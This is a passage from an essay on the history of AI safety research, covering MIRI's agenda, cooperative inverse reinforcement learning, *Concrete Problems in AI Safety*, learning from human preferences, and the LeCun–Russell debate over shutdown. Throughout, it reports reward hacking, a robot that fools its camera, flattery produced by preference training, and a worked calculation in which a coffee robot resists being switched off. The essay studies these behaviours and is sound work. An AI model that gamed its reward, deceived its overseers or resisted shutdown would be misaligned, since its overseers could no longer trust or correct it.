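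This is a more modest case for the research than some of its supporters made. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, call the research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to safety and examine the different arguments for it. If researchers need only clearer concepts, the theory can be useful without describing any real system exactly, but if they hope to build an AI from its equations, it has to fit the methods that produce advanced AI. Dewey's objections weaken this second, more ambitious hope much more than the first. Progress in AI since then has also weakened it, because the strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of ideal agents.

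Despite these doubts, MIRI's funding grew. Open Philanthropy announced a three-year grant of $3.75 million in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). It increased its support partly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. In February 2019 the foundation added $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, so outsiders had much less to go on than the reviewers of 2016.

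### MIRI's own judgement

In *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that the research directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky had too little hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main effort, and were looking for other plans. Soares was describing the newer, mostly private projects, though readers sometimes took him to be admitting that agent foundations had failed. Work on the older problems continued, and Soares listed new mathematics by Garrabrant, and by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, as the most interesting research MIRI had published that year.

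Still, the failure set back MIRI's larger plan. The 2017 projects were its attempt to get from theory to a practical way of building AI, and it had nothing to replace them with. Its leaders continued to believe that alignment required a deep understanding of intelligence, but they became more pessimistic about reaching one in time. By 2024 they had put policy and public communication ahead of research.

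## The view that safety research belonged inside machine learning

### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, also took part. Both shared Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI's strategy. They took the safety of advanced AI seriously, but thought it would probably grow out of the statistical methods AI researchers were already using. MIRI later published a list of the group's disagreements, which all five had approved.

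One question was whether developers could add safety to a system late. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Yudkowsky thought developers could use almost any method for some parts of a Friendly design if they started with one, but probably couldn't add one to a finished AI. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people had done, the later developers could apply it. In his view, building safety in from the start would need less research but would require persuading many more developers to cooperate.

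In the transcript that MIRI released, Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Google had built a program that could see about as well as people do, using statistical methods that hid how it worked. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as the program only supplied beliefs about the world and had no say in how the AI acted or rewrote itself. So he objected to letting a process nobody understood choose a system's plans, not to machine learning as such. In the large neural networks of 2026, the same network does both jobs, interpreting a situation and deciding what to do about it.

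The group also disagreed about whether testing could ever be enough. Yudkowsky accepted that if someone draws from a barrel a thousand times without a failure, the next draw will very probably succeed too, as long as the barrel stays the same. But he argued that a superintelligence would be a different barrel, because it could do things that no tested version could. He imagined an AI that aims to make people smile and at first can do so only by making them happy. Its programmers see thousands of good results, but once the AI is powerful enough, it covers everything with smiley faces instead.

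Steinhardt and Amodei found it implausible that a powerful AI would confuse happiness with a smiley face, because they thought an AI with such a crude picture of the world would not become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, and that the programmers would have misunderstood what it was pursuing. A system can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but it gets no similar evidence that its goal is wrong. This is a good answer to the objection about competence. Steinhardt agreed that giving a system the right goal was a problem, but he expected ordinary developers to work on it, because they would want AI to do things that were hard to specify by hand. He mentioned programs that inferred from a person's driving which kinds of road they preferred.

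On recruitment, Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, and Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed an academic field comparable to string theory. Yudkowsky believed he had to solve between half and four-fifths of a problem before academics could take it up. Amodei thought a clear explanation in English would be enough, because academics are good at making problems precise once they understand them.

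Yudkowsky also said that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. This surprised Steinhardt, who had heard Yudkowsky play the problem down before but had still assumed that anyone building advanced AI would have to overcome it. If a sympathetic expert could misunderstand MIRI's best-known problem, other AI researchers were likely to misunderstand it too.

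The last large disagreement was about whether a capable system must have goals. Amodei thought that a program could understand English as well as people do and still only answer questions. Yudkowsky guessed that such a program would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. He expected people to build advanced AI with the AI's own help, and an AI that helps design itself needs goals for the design. Amodei and Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already got help from compilers and proof checkers, which have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky was wrong about the order, because language models were answering questions in fluent English within ten years, and nobody yet knows how to build a Friendly AI. Language models have since been used as agents, so the argument about more capable systems remains open.

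Both sides agreed that a great deal depended on whether people could look inside an AI and understand it. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because people could do this. When he said that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around.

### Steinhardt's advice

MIRI (2014) summarises a January 2014 conversation in which Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser on how to interest AI researchers. Muehlhauser thought the main difficulty was the number of unfamiliar arguments that separated these researchers from MIRI. Some had told him that human-level AI was 300 years away, and had clearly never thought much about the evidence. Steinhardt suggested that differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger problem. One of the first things he saw on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which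 he disagreed with. He also thought that Yudkowsky's essays tried to convert readers to a particular view, which had attracted many people to LessWrong but was not what sceptical researchers wanted to read.

Steinhardt would have started the argument from software errors. Poorly engineered systems already cause harm, and people increasingly rely on systems that act without supervision. If this continues, engineers will need ways to prevent unacceptable errors. A researcher can accept this argument without any view about superintelligence. Steinhardt himself didn't believe all of MIRI's claims about self-improving AI, but he still thought the problem was very important.

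He would then have shown researchers a specific problem to work on next, such as how to formally specify the properties people intuitively want from a system. He thought this work would be much the same whether human-level AI was 20 years away or 100. Muehlhauser disagreed, since someone who expects AI in 150 years might do better to work on a different danger.

Steinhardt recommended a series of increasingly difficult problems, from those of the systems of the day to those of systems a few decades later. He admitted that the easier problems might need an entirely different kind of work from the harder ones. Muehlhauser thought this would be common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but they may not be able to do this with an AI that is improving itself. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar case for "trustworthy autonomous programs", and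 some people disliked it because they feared it would lead researchers to work on things of almost no value.

### Russell and machines that learn preferences

Stuart Russell's research also began from the fact that people can't write down everything they want. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. A programmer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward, and such rules easily go wrong. In an example from Russell's textbook, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In 1998 Russell had proposed the reverse method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what rewards would explain the behaviour.

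In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell identified two faults in this method of aligning a robot with its owner. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, but a good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show the robot where to find more coffee.

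"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) treated value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, while the robot starts with only a set of probabilities for what they might be. This gives the robot a reason to learn the preferences and the human a reason to teach them, without anyone having to program either behaviour separately.

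In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, but a robot that sees this will conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the first step and gains 4.1 at the second, so acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach.

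Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two players' problem reduces to a problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. To act well, the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current probabilities for the human's preferences. The calculation was still very hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a method that made it exponentially smaller and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. In the larger games that could now be solved, the human taught the robot, and the robot recognised that it was being taught.

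Russell's group also applied the idea to the shutdown button problem. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it was about to make a mistake. But the robot must have the right kind of uncertainty. The researcher Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that if programmers make an error in describing the preferences people might have, the robot can lose its reason to obey.

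### Christiano and present methods

Paul Christiano had helped to produce MIRI's 2012 result about probability and logic, but he came to a very different view of what researchers should work on. In November 2016 he argued that they should concentrate on "prosaic" AI, meaning AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that people would build it, and nobody knew how to align it. Developers might, for example, use reinforcement learning to train a system to run a company for profit, but they had no way to train it to pursue what the shareholders really wanted. As such systems improved, they could become more powerful than their owners and the police.

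Christiano thought researchers could work on aligning prosaic AI almost as well in 2016 as they could once it existed, because the missing details, such as the exact network design, made little difference to any alignment proposal people then had. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times more important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, and he thought AI that arrived early would most likely be prosaic.

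MIRI's researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every approach anyone might try. Strong evidence that MIRI was right would still be valuable, since it might persuade developers to build AI differently or to agree on limits. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he gave some general reasons for optimism: few problems turn out to threaten as much as a tenth of the future's value, and if one thing goes badly, something else may still prevent a catastrophe. These reasons offer little guidance on how to align any particular system. But Christiano chose the right kind of system to study, since the strongest AI of 2026 still consists of large neural networks.

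### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 Amodei, by then at Google Brain, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Steinhardt, Christiano and three others (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It was the paper that did most to turn their view into a research programme. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside, on the grounds that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and led to imprecise speculation. Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". This was a good way to approach AI researchers. Many of them insisted on discussing only short-term issues at the White House symposia that Conn watched that summer (*Transcript*, 2016).

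Amodei and colleagues described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. A third arises when they have a good way to judge its work but it is impractical to use often. The fourth arises while the robot is learning, and the fifth when it applies what it has learned somewhere new.

The first is to avoid negative side effects. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path if that saves time. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it should leave alone. If they penalise any change to the room, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing things. They could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, such as when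 the robot is carrying something heavy. They could also penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings. But a standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice, and the robot might smash the vase in advance to remove its own power to break it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), DeepMind researchers proposed rewarding an agent for keeping other tasks possible, which would discourage it from breaking a vase that it might later be asked to put flowers in.

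The second problem is reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more. If designers reward it for using bleach, because robots that clean well use a lot of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Real programs had already behaved like this. In one experiment, an evolutionary program assigned to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues suggested about ten partial defences, such as combining several rewards, or leaving a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stopping the system if it exploited the loophole.

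The third problem is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when careful judgement takes too long to do often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and it can't ask the office staff about every object. Ideally, its designers would reward it for how satisfied someone would be after inspecting the office for several hours. In practice they have to use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their true reward only occasionally and have to learn which quick checks predict it, and when. For example, an agent might learn to play a video game after seeing its score only a few times.

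Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without making a disastrous mistake. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The fifth problem is distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. The greatest danger is that it may be as confident in the office as it was in the factory. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems that could recognise unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously or ask for help.

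Researchers had studied some of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for years, especially exploration and distributional shift. The paper connected them with worries about much more powerful AI and suggested experiments that a graduate student could begin at once. Trade press coverage such as *Google’s Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* (Crowe, 2016) presented the paper as a list of Google's concerns, which gave the subject a respectability that MIRI could not have given it.

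DeepMind soon turned several of the problems into small computer games. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent moves around a grid and collects a visible reward, while a hidden score tracks whether it behaves as its designers would wish. Two standard learning algorithms collected the visible reward quite well but failed the tests in which that reward left out something important. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm could detect what was missing. Other people could now use the same games to compare solutions.

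The paper's list continued to influence the field. In 2021, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, including Steinhardt and his earlier co-author John Schulman, published a new list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. It gave more attention to monitoring AI systems and to the hazards of using them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the five problems and the cleaning robot to explain accidents.

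### Learning from human preferences

The most influential experiment of this programme was about how to train a system when nobody can write down its reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Asking a person to judge everything the robot did would have taken far too long, so they trained a second neural network to predict the person's judgements. Three processes ran at the same time:

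1. The agent acted in a simulated world and learned to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watched pairs of short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
3. The second network adjusted its predicted rewards to fit the choices that people had made so far.

The third step needs a rule connecting rewards with choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the rule is:

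*Probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))*

The probability is 50 per cent when the totals are equal and about 73 per cent when the first clip is ahead by one point. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning in much the same way. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person would answer at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

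The researchers tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the usual reward or score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did almost as well as robots that learned from the real reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results varied. In the racing game Enduro, human judgements worked better than the real score, because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car as well as for overtaking it. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. For an Atari game, the human labour would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

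The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward existed. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching. The human-feedback results also came from a single run per robot task or game, while the results they were compared with were averages over three or five runs.

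When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The predicted reward had captured only part of the task, and the agent had learned to maximise that part. People therefore had to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changed.

OpenAI applied the method to summarising text in 2020 and to following instructions in general in 2022. In the 2022 project, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been trained this way. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, released later that year, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. Developers in 2026 still use it, together with judgements by other AI models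 and automatic checks, such as testing whether a program runs correctly.

The method teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which is not always true or good for them. Models trained this way often flatter users and agree with their mistakes. People also disagree with one another, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) tried to address. Reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a robot closing its eyes, remains a problem in the large models of 2026.

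### Workshops and laboratory teams

Safety research entered the main AI conferences through workshops, smaller attached meetings that often accept less finished work. In 2016 a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the conference of AAAI, the main American AI association, included a paper by MIRI's Jessica Taylor on agents that deliberately stop short of maximising their goal. That year Steinhardt helped organise workshops on "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NIPS. They covered how systems behave in conditions their designers did not expect, much as he had advised Muehlhauser two years earlier. By 2017 organisers could use the safety community's own word in a title, and NIPS had a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence".

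The laboratories also began to hire people for this work. DeepMind's safety team grew from a handful of researchers in 2016. Amodei had left Google for OpenAI by that August, the date of the Future of Life Institute podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). The DeepMind and OpenAI teams worked together on the preference experiment even though their employers were competing to build advanced AI.

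A researcher in one of these teams had large computers, skilled colleagues and early knowledge of what the next systems would look like, none of which MIRI could offer. But the researcher also depended on a company or laboratory whose main purpose was to make AI more capable, and could easily end up helping with that too. Amodei and Tom Brown, who also worked on the preference experiment, later led the work on GPT-3. OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei and several colleagues were leaving. In 2021 he, Brown and other former OpenAI staff, including Chris Olah, founded Anthropic, which builds advanced AI and studies its safety.

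### The objections

Some people at MIRI thought this programme left out the hardest part of the problem. They did not object to machine learning itself, since MIRI drew up its own agenda for aligning machine learning systems in 2016. In that agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) required that a solution also work for systems much more capable than any that then existed. A method would fail if it was safe only because the system didn't know some fact or hadn't thought of some strategy.

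Most of the early proposals could break down with more capable systems. Amodei and colleagues admitted that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while cheating in less obvious ways. Learning from human preferences also works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. When OpenAI announced the 2017 experiment, it described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but had learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers noticed and corrected this, but people might not notice when a much more intelligent system deceives them.

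Amodei and colleagues did consider the harder problem, and warned that an agent whose reward depends on a person could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They argued that practical work on present systems would probably help against many near and distant risks. Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI later studied how people might supervise answers that are too difficult for them to check, by breaking a hard question into easier ones that AI assistants could help with. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), from DeepMind, proposed a similar method, in which people train simple agents and then use them to help judge the work of more capable ones. Nobody has yet shown that these methods would work on a system far more intelligent than its supervisors. The programme can fairly be criticised for postponing the hardest problem, and the criticism is serious if there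 is little time left to return to it.

The other objection is that the work made AI more capable. MIRI had the same worry about its own research. Muehlhauser had raised it at the 2013 meeting, and from 2018 MIRI kept most of its new results private. Researchers in machine learning mostly published their results, and some openly hoped that these would be useful. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training systems on goals that are hard to specify "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". Preference training did so by helping to turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, which brought in money and encouraged rivals.

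In *AI alignment topics*, a call for research proposals, Christiano asked for work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. This standard is sensible but hard to apply in advance to a method that makes systems both more obedient and more useful. In 2023 he defended the preference research, arguing that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems and that companies would have adopted something like it anyway. The history of the idea gives him some support, since other researchers had been training agents from human ratings and comparisons since at least 2011, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and the 2017 experiment followed the same basic approach on a larger scale. But the safety researchers may still have made this work happen sooner, and nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner.

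## The view that fear of superintelligence was premature or mistaken

Many prominent AI researchers and writers did not think that making advanced AI safe was a problem worth working on. MIRI and its critics in machine learning both thought it was, though they disagreed about how to do it. The skeptics spoke up mostly after 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking brought the subject into the newspapers. Some thought superintelligence was too distant to study usefully, while others thought the fear came from a confused idea of intelligence. They did not form a single school of thought, and a few of their arguments were incompatible.

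### Distance

Andrew Ng led deep learning research at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In 2015 he said he didn't try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't try to solve overpopulation on Mars. He imagined people dying of pollution on a colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, and said that although this would be a pressing problem for them, it is "just not productive to work on that right now" (*Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). In an interview that February, he said he could see no realistic path from the AI he was building to the kind that people feared (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He guessed that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away (Stanford News, *Stanford’s Robot Makers*). In March 2016 he repeated the comparison with Mars and said that the real concern was employment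 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, also thought in 2014 that nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he explained why people expected it sooner. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, we can assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 lacked this knowledge, but people credited it with the wider understanding. Brooks also objected to stories in which a superintelligence arrives in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected many weaker machines to come first, which would give people time to adapt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellow researchers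 in support of a similar view.

Stuart Russell answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nobody was moving billions of people to Mars. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also doubted that experts could rule out an early breakthrough. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

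The example of Szilard shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own subject, though it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough at any particular time. Ng's estimates now look far too long. Language models can answer all of Brooks's questions about frisbees and can also write software. But Ng was also making a claim about whether preparing early was useful, and someone who expected advanced AI in 20 years could still have doubted that anyone in 2015 knew enough to prepare for it.

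Most of the other objections didn't depend on when superintelligence would arrive. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and later became its chief AI scientist, based his on what such a machine would be like. In 2023 he called the fear of extinction "preposterous", according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, although he thinks this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He still expects people to be in charge, like a professor whose research assistants are cleverer than the professor.

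### One scale of intelligence

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that "smarter than humans" was a meaningless phrase. He asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He wrote that no such ranking exists because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator outperforms people at arithmetic. Kelly thought human intelligence was a specialised mixture too, shaped by what our ancestors needed. He expected engineers to build hundreds of other kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things but none better at everything. He argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each task worse than a machine specialised for it.

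Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, took a similar view in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each containing knowledge about some part of the world. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence. He was wrong, since DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced that they aimed to build it.

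In *Human Compatible*, Russell applied Kelly's reasoning to chimpanzees, which may have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's standard, it would therefore be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees' survival depends on what people decide to do. Russell also saw no reason why a machine couldn't surpass people in every ability that mattered. But a machine could be dangerous without doing so, if it was much better than people at planning, persuasion and scientific research.

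Kelly was right that a single number can't capture intelligence, a useful warning against charts that place a mouse, a person and a future machine on one rising line. His prediction about trade-offs has held up less well. The same language models now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and in many of these tasks they have replaced single-purpose programs.

### The explosion

In 2017 Kelly raised several practical objections to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He asked Ray Kurzweil, who replied that each new level of ability took exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms, so ability itself rose one level at a time. Kelly took this to be nearly the opposite of an explosion. He also asked why intelligence should be unlimited when temperature and speed have limits, and how anyone knew that its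 limit wasn't close to the human level.

Kevin Kelly's best argument was against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to discover anything new about particles, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check its results against reality at normal speed. Steven Pinker quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligence that instantly designs a better chip for itself but then has to get a factory built, with materials from all over the world.

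The science fiction writer Ted Chiang added an argument from programming in *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. A good compiler, given its own source code, will produce a faster version of itself. Repeating the process gains nothing, because the new version produces the same output as the old one. To improve it again, somebody has to think of a better compiler.

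Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and member of the rationalist community who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought people underestimated how quickly machines could pass the human level. *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million more to get to people. He suggested a scale based on such differences, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100. A machine that climbed this scale steadily would spend decades below the human range and then cross it in a few years. This doesn't answer Kelly, who denied that there was any such scale, but it does show that a machine's slow progress through the range of animal abilities would not guarantee slow progress through the human range.

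Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer and another sceptic, gave a better answer to the worry that intelligence might have a limit near the human level. In a 2016 talk, he laid out Bostrom's premises before attacking the conclusion. He remarked that someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah, yet people went on to build motorcycles. The limit on speed that evolution reached in animals didn't apply to machines.

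There is also now some evidence of exponential progress, at least by one measure. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The finding covers software work and not intelligence in general, but it is the sort of regular doubling that Kelly looked for and couldn't find.

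The argument about thinkism is stronger. It makes it very hard to believe that a machine could cure cancer over a weekend, or go from ordinary to all-powerful in an hour. It's weaker as an argument against faster AI research, because software experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow. It also has more bearing on how fast AI would improve than on where that would lead, since a machine that took 20 years to become far more capable than people could still have goals they hadn't intended. Kelly accepted that the chance of a superhuman AI was above zero and that engineers should try to give AI human values. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which justifies some research but shouldn't govern everything else people do.

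### No wish to dominate

Many sceptics thought that people who feared superintelligence were confusing intelligence with ambition. Pinker compared the fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, might one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In this view, people want to dominate rivals and gather resources because natural selection is competitive, but an engineer has no need to give a machine those desires.

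LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador developed the point in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). Intelligence helped our violent primate ancestors gain power, they wrote, but it doesn't produce a drive for power "any more than horns do". Orangutans are very intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They thought a machine would pursue whatever goals people set for it, and that people should worry more about weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

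Bostrom would accept much of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and neither he nor Omohundro assumed that machines would inherit the instincts of apes. They argued that power and survival help with almost any goal. LeCun and Zador didn't discuss that argument in their article, and the evidence about elephants and testosterone doesn't bear on it.

### The coffee robot

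Soon afterwards, LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where a commenter named Elliot Olds objected that a machine built to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it couldn't make money while it was off. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and several others joined in. The discussion, transcribed on *LessWrong* as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is probably the decade's clearest public argument between leading AI researchers on this question.

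Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. He said the robot would press the button however small the chance of being switched off, even with no hatred or survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else counts, and the person will switch the robot off before it gets there with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it goes straight for the coffee and 1 if it presses the button first, so pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero.

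Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that no sane designer would leave out a rule against harming people. Both objections change the sum. Let *r* be the chance that attacking the person gets the robot destroyed before it can fetch the coffee, and let *c* be a penalty that the designers attach to the attack. Pressing the button now gives an expected reward of 1 − *r* − *c*, so the robot presses it only if:

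*p > r + c*

If the chance of being switched off is one per cent, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to protect the person.

Russell accepted that designers could add penalties but doubted that they could think of everything that needed one. Zador, for example, meant to be reassuring when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. A penalty for harming people wouldn't stop a robot from doing that, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

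LeCun listed five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. They would also include a way to add new safeguards later.
4. Any machine depends on physical equipment that people can attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
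5. People could build a second machine whose only purpose was to stop the first, and it would win because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The first reason holds for a robot that makes one cup and has no doubt that it has succeeded. But Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips shows how even a limited goal can leave work to do. The third assumes that the robot will let people change its goals, although it may have a reason to stop them. LeCun gave no evidence that a specialised machine would always win, and Bengio pointed out that the defending machines would carry weapons and might have badly chosen goals too. The fourth reason is the strongest, at least while machines depend on power stations and chip factories that people run.

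Zador also thought that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan. He compared it to solving *X + Y = 4* with 642 and −638, which is correct but strange. In December 2019 the researcher Alexander Turner posted a mathematical result about how often power helps across many possible goals, and he and several colleagues published a fuller version in 2021. For example, if a machine can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is given a random reward, being switched off has the highest reward in only a quarter of cases. In the other three-quarters, the best plan avoids it. This supports Russell on shutdown, but it doesn't show that the best plan usually involves killing anyone. Real systems also don't plan perfectly or get their goals at random.

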